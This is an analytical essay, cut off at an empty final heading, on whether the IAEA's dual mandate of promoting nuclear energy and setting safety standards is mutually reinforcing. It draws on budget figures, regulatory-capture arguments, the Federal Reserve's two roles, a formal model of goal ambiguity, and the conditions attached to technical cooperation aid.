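# Do promotion and safety reinforce each other in international agencies? The case for and against mixed mandates

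## How one agency came to promote nuclear energy and set safety standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It helps states put nuclear technology to civilian use, publishes safety standards for nuclear plants and radiation sources, and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At the end of 2024 it had 180 member states and 2,562 staff, according to its annual report for that year. A Director General runs it under a Board of Governors of 35 states, and all members usually meet once a year in a General Conference.

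The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a proposal that US President Dwight Eisenhower made in 1953, when hopes for atomic energy ran high. Three years later, eighty-one countries approved its founding charter, the Statute (Hibbs, 2017, *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*). The founders gave the agency a mixed mandate, meaning a legal duty both to spread a technology and to help make it safe. People have long disputed whether the IAEA's two jobs help or hinder each other, and the question has come up again in proposals for an international AI agency that would both share benefits and set safety rules.

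### What the Statute provides

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA's objectives are to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Safety is not among them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, included the safe use of atomic energy when he summarised the agency's twin objectives in a 1998 speech published by the IAEA, but that was his interpretation of the text.

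Safety first appears in Article III.A, which lists seven things the agency may do. Four are promotional: supporting research and its practical application, arranging supplies of materials and equipment, exchanging information, and training scientists. The fifth is the inspection system against military use, and the seventh lets the agency acquire its own facilities. The sixth, Article III.A.6, authorises the agency to establish or adopt standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". The agency applies these standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. It applies them to other operations only if the states concerned ask.

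Under the Statute, the agency's power over safety depends largely on the assistance it gives. Article XI requires the Board to consider whether a project's proposed health and safety standards are adequate before approving it. Article XII then lets the agency prescribe safety measures for the project, send inspectors, and suspend help if the recipient does not correct problems. If the agency supplied nothing, it could require almost no one to meet its safety standards. The drafters thus wrote into law perhaps the earliest form of the idea that promotion and safety support each other. But this arrangement had much force only if states got their reactors and fuel through the agency. Nuclear power became a commercial business instead, and Hibbs describes the agency settling into a supporting role of training, planning and advice.

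### What the agency does now

Promotion means work that aims to spread a technology's use, and much of the IAEA's promotion is unrelated to power stations. Its technical cooperation programme gives member states training, equipment and expert help, regularly in areas such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. The programme reached 151 countries and territories in 2024. For nuclear power, the agency helps governments plan their energy supply, train staff and compare reactor designs. It counts about 50 member states with an interest in nuclear energy.

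The agency also advocates nuclear energy fairly openly. In 2024 it organised the first Nuclear Energy Summit with Belgium. Rafael Grossi, its current Director General, wrote afterwards that the leaders and senior officials at the summit had agreed on "concrete steps to boost nuclear capacity". In October 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that world nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to The Indian Awaaz's *IAEA Chief Highlights Nuclear Power’s Growing Role in Energy Security* (2026).

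The IAEA's safety work aims to prevent accidents and harm from radiation. *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the agency's yearly report to member states, has sections on conventions, safety standards, peer reviews, the safety of installations, radiation protection and transport. In a peer review, foreign experts assess a plant or a regulator at the host state's invitation, and their findings are not binding. For example, Operational Safety Review Teams visit power plants, and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service examines national regulators. The agency also kept staff at Ukraine's nuclear plants through the war, with 86 rotations in 2024.

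Safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, are separate from its safety work. Safeguards inspectors compare a plant's fuel with its records or look for broken seals on storage casks, while safety engineers ask whether the backup generators would survive a flood, and a reactor can pass either test and fail the other. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Hibbs explains that safeguards are obligations under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the agreements that follow from it, whereas the agency's safety work has no comparable treaty duty behind it.

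Much of the comment on the agency's conflicting roles is about safeguards. A few weeks after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Brumfiel's *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls* referred to the IAEA's "multiple and seemingly contradictory roles", and the contradiction it described was between promoting nuclear power and guarding against the spread of weapons technology. Friendlier accounts can also focus on safeguards. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012) calls the agency's help to developing countries an essential part of the non-proliferation bargain, in which states renounce nuclear weapons and get access to the peaceful technology. That bargain may well be a good one, but it does not show whether helping a country plan a reactor makes the reactor safer.

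The agency's spending gives a rough idea of how much of its work is promotional. Three of the six budget lines in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) largely cover promotion, though none is called that.

| Line in the 2026 operational regular budget | Kind of work | € million |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | Mainly promotion | 47.7 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environmental protection | Mainly promotion | 48.5 |
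| Management of technical cooperation | Mainly promotion | 31.1 |
| Nuclear safety and security | Safety, plus protection against theft and sabotage | 42.8 |
| Nuclear verification | Safeguards | 171.4 |
| Policy, management and administration | All of these | 94.6 |

Safety and security together get a quarter of what safeguards get, and somewhat less than the nuclear power line. These sums exclude the technical cooperation programme, for which the agency expected €129.1 million in 2026. About €34 million of that was for safety projects, in fields such as radiation protection, radioactive waste and reactor safety. The nuclear power line also pays for work on waste and on dismantling old plants, so the agency's work is hard to divide cleanly into promotion and safety. The overlap might mean that the two jobs belong together, or it might only reflect how the agency keeps its accounts. Either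 way, it makes the effect of one job on the other hard to measure.

### Capture, and the puzzle of Article 8

Capture occurs when an agency's decisions come to serve the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. A town's restaurant inspectors, for example, might begin to rely on restaurant owners for information, goodwill and later jobs, and stop closing dirty kitchens, even though their legal duty is still to protect diners. With a mixed mandate, the legal duty itself creates the conflict. Suppose that the law requires a national aviation office both to increase air travel and to certify aircraft as safe. If an airline asks to postpone a repair until after the holiday season, the law gives officials reasons both to agree and to refuse.

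A mixed mandate and regulatory capture can each exist without the other. The usual worry is that a mixed mandate makes capture easier, since a company that wants leniency will be dealing with officials whose job includes helping the industry grow.

Governments have acted on this worry at home. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, adopted by a diplomatic conference in 1994, requires each party to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence and money. Each party must also take steps to ensure "an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. Under Article 28, the IAEA provides the secretariat for the parties' meetings, although its own first objective is to enlarge the use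 of atomic energy.

The IAEA's mixed mandate does not breach the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The convention defines a regulatory body as one with legal authority to grant licences, and it leaves licensing, inspection and enforcement to states. The agency has no such authority over national plants, and as the convention's secretariat it does little more than convene meetings and pass on documents.

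But this legal answer is limited. Article 8 presumably rests on the idea that people responsible for a technology's growth judge its dangers poorly. If that is true, it applies to people and organisations generally, including those that write standards and conduct reviews. The effect may well be weaker where a lenient judgement cannot lead directly to a licence, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much weaker.

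In his 1998 speech ElBaradei said that people often misunderstand the twin role as a contradiction. He argued that the founders never intended the agency to promote nuclear energy commercially or to be partisan; they meant it to be a centre for objective analysis and advice. Findlay calls the agency a "disinterested promoter" and credits its independence from the nuclear industry. This is a fair reply to the cruder suspicions, since the IAEA sells no reactors, but it is less convincing as a complete answer. Governments can still influence an agency that is independent of companies, and the Statute reserves seats on the Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, some of which have reactor exporters to protect. Officials can also want nuclear power to grow simply because promoting it is their job.

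### Three claims that need different evidence

Defenders of the combination make at least three claims, which are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is the coexistence claim, that one agency can perform both functions without harming safety. Testing it requires cases where the two functions conflicted. For example, a review might find a country's new regulator unready while the agency's energy staff are helping the same government keep to a construction schedule. The test is whether the agency reports the finding on time and in plain words. Years without such a conflict are weak evidence. Hibbs, who mentions critics' charge of a "fundamental conflict" between promotion and the agency's safety and non-proliferation work, offers a small piece of evidence from a case where the two could have conflicted. Before a 2006 IAEA seminar for states newly interested in nuclear power, an East African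 delegation leader told him that his country aimed to have its first plant in ten years. After four days, the leader said it would need thirty. Here the agency's promotional side slowed a project down, contrary to what one would expect of a promoter, but the evidence is a single conversation.

The reinforcement claim is that promotion and safety work each make the other more effective. Showing that promotion does no damage would not establish this, and the help might run in only one direction. Good evidence would show that states which received assistance went on to adopt the agency's standards or invite reviews more often than similar states which did not, and that safety work in turn led to wider use of the technology. Finding similar states is hard because a government that has decided to build a reactor will probably ask for training and invite reviewers for the same reason, so the two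 would rise together even if neither caused the other. Reinforcement can also coexist with harm, since assistance could bring a state within reach of reviewers but also make those reviewers more lenient.

The single-agency claim is that combining the functions beats having two agencies. No worldwide agency deals only with nuclear safety, so the evidence for this comparison has to come from elsewhere, such as national regulators before and after a government separated them from promotion, or separate organisations that cooperate. The IAEA runs a joint centre on nuclear techniques in farming with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so experts can evidently work together across an organisational boundary. A defender of the single agency would need to show that such cooperation costs more or achieves less than a merger. The single-agency claim could survive even if the coexistence claim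 failed, because some loss of rigour might be worth accepting if hardly any states would join a body that offered only safety rules.

The case for reinforcement rests mainly on four arguments. First, nuclear expertise is scarce, and a single agency can use the same specialists for both promotion and safety. Second, assistance gives states a reason to join, and membership exposes them to safety standards and reviews. Third, the industry needs safety in order to grow because, in ElBaradei's words, public acceptance "depends critically on a demonstrated, consistent record of safety". Fourth, the industry has little to gain from capturing an agency that cannot license, fine or shut down a plant. Strictly, the fourth argument supports only the claim that promotion and safety can coexist, since it explains why promotion might do little harm to safety but not why it would improve it.

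## One pool of experts for promotion and safety

One argument for mixed mandates is that they make better use of scarce experts. Few people understand in detail how a power reactor behaves, and a country that wants its first reactor may have hardly any of them. Helping to build a plant and judging whether it is safe require much of the same knowledge. For example, an engineer who advises on a site and a safety reviewer who visits ten years later both have to know how the ground there moves in an earthquake and whether the cooling water could fail. An agency that does both jobs can therefore use the same engineer for both, while separate agencies might need two.

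Another part of the argument is that promotion and safety work each produce information useful to the other. Officials who help a government plan its electricity supply may find out, long before anyone invites a safety review, that its radiation inspectors have left for better-paid jobs. Safety reviewers see what goes wrong at working plants, and the agency can use this when it advises the next country.

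These premises are probably true, but it does not follow that people with the same knowledge should have the same employer. A surgeon and an expert who testifies against surgeons in court may have the same training, but few patients would want both to answer to the same hospital. Defenders of the single agency must also show that splitting the experts between two agencies would lose something important.

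### The Federal Reserve's defence of its two jobs

US central bankers made a well-known version of the information argument in 2010. The Federal Reserve sets US monetary policy, largely by moving interest rates, and also supervises banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking supervision away from it. In *The Public Policy Case for a Role for the Federal Reserve*, a paper he sent to the Senate banking committee as the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2010) argued that central banking and bank supervision each made the Fed better at the other. Lanka Business Online (2010) reported his warning that, without supervision, the Fed would struggle to get the information it needed in time.

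As lender of last resort, the Fed may have hours in a panic to decide whether a bank that asks for a loan is short of cash or actually bankrupt. Examiners who already know the bank's loans can answer much faster than outsiders. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation on regulators that also have other jobs, recounts that defenders of the Fed made this argument at a House hearing in March 2010 and added that contact with banks provided data for setting interest rates. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Message from the President on the Supervisory Role*, the bank's president objected to a Senate bill that would have left the Fed supervising only holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. He said that regional information shaped his contributions to rate-setting meetings and that the bill would weaken Main Street's influence on monetary policy.

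Critics at the hearing had a good counter-example in Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had officials on site before it failed. Neither the New York Fed nor the securities regulator stopped it from hiding its debts with what one congressman called "accounting gimmicks", so being close to a bank evidently does not guarantee that officials will act on what they could learn there. The critics also saw a conflict of interest, since the Fed might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as their supervisor. Calomiris (2009), in *Reassessing the Regulatory Role of the Fed*, wanted to remove day-to-day supervision from the Fed for a different reason. He thought it drew the Fed into politics, which threatened both the independence of monetary policy and the quality of regulation.

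Congress left bank supervision with the Fed, created a vice chairman to oversee it, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau. This political settlement did not establish who was right about the information.

The parallel with the IAEA is useful but loose. Setting interest rates is not the same as promoting banks, so the Fed's two jobs probably conflict less than those of an agency meant to make an industry grow. The Fed's examiners can also demand a bank's books, while the IAEA's advisers mostly learn what governments choose to tell them. Bernanke was also defending his own institution's powers. He began his testimony at the March hearing, *The Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision* (Bernanke, 2010), by noting that the Fed, which oversaw about 5,000 bank holding companies, shared supervision with other agencies, so some useful information must already have been passing between them.

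### A model of when to combine two jobs

Carrigan's dissertation formally models the choice between one agency and two. In his example, a politician wants to prevent a large oil spill and to collect a certain amount of oil tax. Achieving both goals is worth 1 + δ to her, where δ is a bonus for joint success, and achieving neither is worth 0. Preventing the spill alone is worth α, a number between 0 and 1, and collecting the tax alone is worth 1 − α, so α measures how much she cares about safety compared with revenue.

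She has a fixed budget to divide between the two goals. Outside conditions, such as the price of oil, make each goal either achievable or hopeless at any given time, with even odds. If a goal is achievable, the chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on it.

With two agencies, the politician divides the budget before anyone knows the conditions, and each agency spends its own share. With one agency, the staff see the conditions for both goals first and then divide the money. But they do not know α. They have only a belief about which goal the politician prefers and a level of confidence in that belief, which Carrigan calls c. This uncertainty among staff about which goal comes first is called goal ambiguity. It does not arise in separate agencies because each has only one goal.

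To see where the gain comes from, suppose the politician values the two goals equally, the bonus δ is 1, and the conditions for one goal are unrelated to those for the other. There are then four equally likely situations.

| Situation | Expected payoff, one agency | Expected payoff, two agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals achievable | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only spill prevention achievable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
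| Only tax collection achievable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Neither achievable | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7/16 | 5/16 |

The single agency does better only when one goal is hopeless, because it can put its whole budget into the other goal, while two agencies waste half of theirs. Neither of the two can hand its money to the other, so in this model sharing information about their conditions doesn't help unless someone can also move resources.

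The loss comes from goal ambiguity and arises only when both goals are achievable, since otherwise the agency can easily see where the money should go. Suppose that the politician cares three times as much about preventing spills as about collecting tax, and that δ is 2. An agency that knew this would spend 62.5% of its budget on preventing spills, compared with 50% if it had no idea which goal she preferred and 37.5% if it was sure she preferred tax. Carrigan points out that if the agency has the wrong belief, the politician is better off when it is unsure of that belief, so she might sometimes gain by staying vague.

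In Carrigan's analysis, combining the jobs becomes more attractive as the bonus for joint success grows, and as an agency with the right belief about the politician's priorities becomes surer of it. The choice also depends on how far outside conditions affect the two goals in the same way. If both goals are always achievable or hopeless together, there is never a reason to move money between them, and ambiguity makes two agencies the better choice. Carrigan concludes that the power to shift money is most valuable when the conditions are unrelated, because a politician who knows how they are linked can plan for it. That does not hold in the example above. If exactly one goal is achievable at any time, the single agency's advantage doubles, from 1/8 to 1/4, because the politician knows that one goal is hopeless but not which one.

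Nuclear accidents may create conditions of this kind. Carrigan notes that the Fukushima disaster made nuclear power harder to promote in Japan, while the new safety regulator had an easier task because nearly all the reactors were shut. Findlay, writing a year after the accident, expected fewer states to ask the IAEA about starting nuclear programmes and saw a "golden opportunity" for the agency to press for higher safety standards. An agency that could quickly move engineers from planning new plants to reviewing old ones would have had an advantage. The IAEA's gain would depend on how freely it can move staff and money between budget lines that its member states approve.

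Two of Carrigan's assumptions limit what we can learn about the IAEA from his model. The first is that the agency faithfully tries to do what the politician wants. A single agency that understood her priorities could therefore never do worse than two agencies, since it would share her goals and know more. This leaves out the main worry about mixed mandates, that staff who promote a technology will come to want different things than the public does. Carrigan defends the assumption as a way to isolate the effect of ambiguity. That seems reasonable, but it means we cannot use the model to weigh the gains from coordination against the risk of capture.

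He also assumes one politician, or several who agree. The IAEA answers to governments that disagree about whether nuclear power should exist. Findlay mentions Austria, Ireland and New Zealand as opponents of nuclear energy, and China, France, India, Russia and the United States as supporters. IAEA staff trying to work out how much weight to give safety would therefore find no single α. Goal ambiguity is likely to be worse at the IAEA than in the model, and clearer instructions would be harder to get. Even in the US, where instructions should be easier to clarify, Carrigan found that regulatory agencies with other functions performed worse on average.

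### What a newcomer gets when it asks for help

The expertise argument is more concrete in the IAEA's dealings with states that have no nuclear power. When a government asks the agency for help getting a reactor, the agency urges it to study *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power*, a guide that Findlay describes as "exhaustive". The requirements include a nuclear law and an independent regulator. Much of the advice the government receives is therefore about what it must do to run a reactor safely.

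This is a plausible way for promotion to help safety, and it uses pooled expertise. To advise a government on what to do in which order, someone has to know how long it takes to train an inspector and how early in a project the regulator must be ready to examine a design. The advice also reaches many governments. In July 2009, according to Findlay, the agency's head of nuclear energy expected to assist 38 national and six regional programmes over the next two years, three times as many as in the previous period. Findlay recommends that the agency use this interest to promote safety, security and non-proliferation.

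The East African delegate who changed his ten-year plan to a thirty-year plan at the seminar Hibbs attended may be an example of this effect. About two dozen states attended, and Hibbs reports that one delegate changed his mind. He may have been worried about the cost of a reactor or the size of his country's electricity grid rather than safety. Hibbs doesn't say whether the delegate's government adopted the longer timetable, and a country can take thirty years and still end up with a weak regulator. Hibbs says that the IAEA, like every country with nuclear power, faces the challenge of keeping promotion separate from regulatory work.

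Following the states that asked for advice would provide better evidence. A researcher could check how many had a working regulator before they ordered a reactor, and whether any went ahead after the agency told them they were not ready.

### What nuclear experts may not see

People who have spent their careers in an industry tend to share its outlook. A reactor engineer may have excellent judgement about pumps and valves and still assume that the world needs more reactors. The agency's forecasts give some support to this worry. Findlay recounts that in 1974 it projected that developing countries might want 140 nuclear power plants, but they built only a handful. In 2009 its website claimed that 60 countries were considering nuclear power. Findlay thinks this figure came from a list of every country that had ever asked the agency about nuclear power, at any level. A project he worked on found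 that only about half that many had serious intentions.

These are mistakes about demand, and an expert can be too hopeful about sales and still be strict about safety. Findlay also finds the agency's recent projections usually more sober than the industry's. Dividing the agency would not remove the problem, because a safety-only body would have to hire from the same small profession. But division would remove some of the pressure on those experts, because safety reviewers would not work under a Director General who also gives speeches about tripling nuclear capacity.

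A different weakness is that the pool contains only one kind of expert. Findlay points out that the IAEA has neither the mandate nor the technical competence to advise states on alternatives to nuclear power, such as other low-carbon sources. It can refer them to the International Energy Agency, but that agency is obliged to help only its own members, which are developed countries. The World Bank may help a developing country plan and pay for energy projects, though Findlay does not consider it a full substitute.

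This matters for safety because some countries would do best not to build a reactor. ElBaradei told an interviewer in 2009 that he never preached for nuclear energy, that the choice was a sovereign decision, and that the agency provided "all the information a country needs". But a government deciding whether to build a reactor also needs to know what wind or gas would cost. The IAEA can explain how hard nuclear power is, which may be enough to deter the government, but it cannot advise on what to do instead.

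### Which gains need a single agency

Economists usually recommend giving two tasks to one organisation when doing one helps with the other. Carrigan and Poole accept this in *Structuring Regulators* (2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulation, but they point out that agencies often put staff with conflicting goals into separate divisions. This reduces confusion, but it can also lose the shared knowledge that justified combining the tasks. The IAEA, which has separate departments for nuclear energy and nuclear safety, faces the same trade-off. The more its defenders rely on this separation to protect safety judgements, the less benefit they can claim from pooling experts.

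The US Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling and collected oil and gas revenue until 2010, shows that staff within one agency can still fail to share information. Before 1982, two agencies divided this work, and Carrigan and Poole report that their failure to coordinate cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The new agency combined the work but kept its tax collectors in Colorado, over a thousand miles from the Gulf of Mexico, where most of the offshore staff worked. According to Carrigan, the offshore staff then failed to pass on corrected production reports that the tax auditors needed.

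Sharing experts seems to be the benefit that least requires a single agency. The IAEA's peer reviews already rely on scarce foreign specialists who work for other organisations. Separate promotion and safety bodies could lend each other engineers in the same way, although they might compete for the best ones.

Exchanging information is harder. Carrigan and Poole suggest that formal agreements between agencies can make up for some of what separation loses. Such agreements may well be enough for routine matters, such as reports of equipment failures, but they are less likely to work for sensitive or informal knowledge. An adviser who hears over dinner that a minister plans to dismiss the head of the nuclear regulator can tell a colleague in the same agency the next morning, but might not write to another organisation about it. On the other hand, governments may talk more freely to an adviser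 if they know that safety reviewers will not hear about it.

Moving staff and money quickly between promotion and safety requires someone with authority over both. That could be one Director General, or a governing board that oversees two separate bodies and can shift funds between them. A board would be slower, but it would leave a public record whenever it took money from safety.

The advice to newcomers is perhaps the benefit that two separate agencies would find hardest to provide. An agency that only promoted nuclear power could still hand out a list of safety requirements, and some promoters already do something similar. Hibbs reports that Western governments whose companies sell reactors routinely urge newcomers to invite IAEA reviews, even before the first plant is finished. An agency that dealt only with safety could write an equally good list, but a government that wanted a reactor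 would have less reason to ask it for advice.

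## Assistance as a reason for states to join

A government that wants help with reactors or cancer treatment has a reason to join the IAEA that a safety-only agency could not offer. Defenders of the mixed mandate argue that this is good for safety because member states' engineers can attend the agency's courses, their regulators can help draft the standards, and their officials regularly hear what other governments expect of them. Without the aid, many of these states might have stayed away. Some proposals to share the benefits of AI internationally use the same reasoning.

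The argument works only if assistance attracts states that would otherwise have stayed out and membership leads those states to use nuclear technology more safely. The evidence that assistance attracts members is much stronger than the evidence that membership improves safety.

### Why most members belong

Hibbs writes that technical cooperation is the main reason for the great majority of member states to belong to the IAEA. Findlay agrees that it is a major reason for developing countries to join and stay. He adds that it leads them to support other agency work they consider marginal to their own interests.

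The governments concerned say much the same. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told the Board of Governors in June 2026 that promoting and transferring nuclear technology is the agency's "main statutory function". The bloc praised the agency's peer reviews and asked it to keep helping newcomers strengthen their safety systems. But it said nuclear safety "should not hamper" the transfer of technology. These governments seem to welcome safety work as a service but resist it when it might limit what they receive.

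Some states' reasons for disengaging from the IAEA also lend the argument some support. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* describes governments, particularly in the Global South, that have disengaged from the agency because they cannot see how it would be useful to them. It attributes this partly to other governments' overemphasis on security and safeguards. An agency that offered no assistance would presumably have even less appeal.

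Diplomats who want more aid have an incentive to say that aid is why their states belong to the IAEA, so we should treat such statements with some caution. States may also join for prestige or for a chance at a seat on the Board. We cannot observe how many would have joined an IAEA that offered no technical cooperation.

The countries with the most reactors need the agency's help least and have other reasons to be members. Assistance probably matters most to countries with no reactor, which want help with hospitals, crops or water. The dangers in that work are smaller than those of a reactor, but an abandoned radiotherapy source killed four people in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. The argument that assistance attracts members is therefore stronger for radiation protection, and for countries planning a first reactor, than for the safety of most of the world's nuclear power plants.

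### The bargain over money

The Statute does not mention the technical cooperation programme by name, and the agency's regular budget pays only for managing it. The projects depend largely on the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which member states contribute voluntarily. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, gave the agency far more safeguards work. Richer states wanted to finance this work and developing countries wanted more aid, so the two groups agreed to link growth in safeguards funding to growth in the fund. Hibbs says some participants saw the agreement as a cynical compromise.

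| Year | Safeguards budget | Technical Cooperation Fund | Fund as a share of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $1.2 million | About $5 million | Over 400% |
| 1994 | About $100 million | About $50 million | About 50% |
| 2017 | €135 million | €90 million | About 67% |

Despite the link, the safeguards budget grew about eightyfold between 1970 and 1994, while the fund grew about tenfold. The link may also have weakened since 2017. The fund's target for 2024 was €96 million, according to IAEA figures, only 7% above the 2017 sum, while the verification line in the 2026 budget is 27% above Hibbs's figure for safeguards in 2017. The years do not match exactly, but the G-77 and China also complained of a gap in June 2026, when they contrasted the fund with the money available for "non-promotional activities".

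Many members pay nothing into the fund. Of the 177 states the IAEA counted for 2024, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid none. The fund still comes close to its target because the largest donors pay, and payments for 2025 reached 99.6%, according to the G-77 and China. The agency's overall finances were worse. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement to the same June meeting, cited the Director General's warning that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August.

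Donors have accepted the bargain without much enthusiasm. Findlay says that they often see technical cooperation as something they must fund to keep safeguards and safety work going, and that they have long resented the "implied extortion" of tying the two budgets together. State Department officials give a similar reason for US payments in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They say that paying the full US share helps maintain political support for the agency, including for safeguards.

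This is fairly good evidence that aid can win support for an agency's less popular work. But the budget link applied to safeguards, with no matching promise on safety. Safety gained only indirectly, for example through technical cooperation projects that train radiation inspectors.

### What a condition changes

Conditionality means making assistance depend on whether the recipient meets stated requirements. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose complying with the agency's safety standards would cost a state 5, in inspectors' salaries, new equipment and delays. The state itself would gain 2 from being safer, and the agency's assistance is worth 4 to it. Joining is free, and nobody can force a member to comply.

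| What the state does | Its payoff if aid is unconditional | Its payoff if only compliant states get aid |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Joins but does not comply | 4 | 0 |
| Joins and complies | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 |

With unconditional aid, the state joins but ignores the standards, because it would lose 5 by complying and gain only 2. With conditional aid, its best choice is to join and comply, which gives it a payoff of 1.

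Donors could have good reason to pay for this aid. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, so neighbouring countries also gain when a state runs its reactors safely. If their gain is 6 and the aid costs them 4, they are better off by 2.

But the condition works only if the aid is worth more than 3 and the state believes the agency would withhold it for ignoring the standards. If a state that ignores the standards has an even chance of keeping its aid, ignoring them is worth 2 on average, while complying is worth only 1. Complying is at least as good only if the chance of losing the aid is 75% or more. If another supplier offers unconditional help and the state can accept only one offer, it will prefer that help whenever it is worth more than 1.

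Conditions may also drive some states away. A state whose compliance costs were 7 would lose 1 by accepting conditional aid, so it would stay out. With unconditional aid it would have joined, even if it did not comply. Whether that matters depends on how much membership achieves without compliance.

Defenders of unconditional aid can reply that assistance can change a state's cost and gain from complying. Training inspectors lowers the cost of compliance, and officials who study past accidents may come to value safety more. If the cost fell from 5 to 3 and the state's own gain rose from 2 to 4, the state would comply without any threat. This is probably the best version of the membership argument, but it depends on the kind of aid. A course for reactor inspectors might have this effect, but help with sterilising fruit flies would not.

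### Conditions in the agency's rules

The agency's assistance has always come with conditions. Articles XI and XII of the Statute attach safety requirements to each project, and in February 1979 the Board approved more detailed rules, the IAEA's *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (INFCIRC/267). Under these rules, the agency's safety standards apply, "where relevant, to operations making use of technical assistance provided". Recipients must use the help only for peaceful purposes. Safeguards apply if the help makes a "substantial contribution" to any of four sensitive activities: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and handling plutonium.

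Each government must also sign an agreement before it receives help. The standard agreement includes provisions on safety and the physical protection of nuclear material, and Findlay counts 115 member states that had signed it by 2010.

As under the Statute, the safety condition covers only operations that the agency assists. It applies to a radiotherapy unit that the agency helps a hospital set up, but not to a power reactor that the same country buys from a foreign company without the agency's help.

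The 1979 rules also restrict what the agency can demand. They make every member eligible for assistance, with priority for developing countries, and forbid political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. Hibbs reports that the share of states receiving funding rose from 20% in 1980 to nearly 100% in 1990, including developed countries. The agency can't easily use assistance to reward good conduct when nearly every state receives it.

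The adoption of the rules gives some evidence of how states react to conditions on aid. The Board held a roll-call vote after an unusually heated debate. According to Findlay, Argentina, Brazil and India voted against the rules, and Argentina and India then withdrew from technical cooperation. Argentina later returned, while India took part only in training courses. Both countries gave up aid but stayed in the agency, so tighter conditions do not necessarily make states leave. However, the dispute was over restrictions meant to prevent weapons work, and India already had a substantial nuclear programme. A poorer country facing a costly safety condition might react differently.

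### How firmly the agency applies them

Conditions have little effect if nobody checks whether a project meets them. Findlay writes that for years the Board received its list of projects, sometimes close to 1,000, only a week or so before it had to decide, and that even the largest delegations could not study them all carefully. The agency rejected few projects on substantive grounds.

GAO examined the programme's record from 1997 to 2007. The US Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 project proposals between 1998 and 2006 to see whether any might help a country build nuclear weapons. For 1,519 of these (97%), the reviewers received only the project's title. They nevertheless identified 43 proposals that raised possible concerns or needed more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of them.

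These numbers measure how much information the US reviewers had, and the agency's own staff had more. The Safeguards Department began reviewing projects for weapons risks in 2004, but it kept its results confidential, so GAO could not judge how good those reviews were. The US reviewers were also looking for weapons risks, not unsafe plants. Still, the findings show that a major donor could not check for itself whether most projects met the conditions.

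Counting project titles could also give a misleading measure of the agency's safety assistance. In 2006 Iran submitted a proposal called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", which asked for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type that can produce plutonium for weapons. The agency's staff approved it for funding, and the Board turned it down only after the United States and other countries objected.

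Vetting has since improved. Findlay reports that in November 2011 the agency gave member states access to 3,000 to 4,000 draft proposals about seven weeks before the decision. By then, he says, staff routinely checked projects for safety, security and proliferation concerns.

Even when the agency knows about a problem, it has been slow to withhold aid. GAO found that 17 countries and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2007 received about $6.7 million in aid that year. Thirteen of them were parties to the non-proliferation treaty and had missed its deadline for concluding such an agreement, most by more than ten years. Agency officials told GAO that the Statute gave the staff no power to restrict particular countries' aid, even if the Board had found those countries in violation of their obligations. The head of technical cooperation said that "there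 are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. Findlay points out that nothing prevents the Board itself from refusing aid.

The Board rarely seems eager to withhold assistance. It found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but restrictions on Iran's projects came only in February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted. In November 2008 the Board approved a study for a nuclear power plant in Syria while the agency was still investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. ElBaradei defended Syria's right to assistance, arguing that it was innocent until proven guilty. If states suspected of weapons work did not quickly lose aid, a government with weak reactor inspections probably had little reason to fear losing it.

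The case of Iran also shows why the agency cannot easily use safety assistance to enforce safety conditions. According to the IAEA (2007), the Security Council's resolution still allowed technical cooperation for "food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes". This exemption is sensible, because refusing safety help to a country that is running nuclear facilities could cause an accident. The countries that would lose training for their inspectors are also the ones that need it most. To enforce safety conditions, the agency would have to withhold something else, such as help with planning new reactors.

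Recipients would probably resist conditions on assistance. Findlay writes that many developing countries regard technical cooperation as aid they are entitled to, and that some apparently see it as reparations for colonial rule. In June 2026, the G-77 and China maintained that nuclear security should not be a condition for technical cooperation and that the 1979 screening rules were sufficient. Assistance given as an entitlement can still attract members, perhaps better than a conditional offer would, but it gives the agency little influence over what they do after they join.

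### Other places to get help

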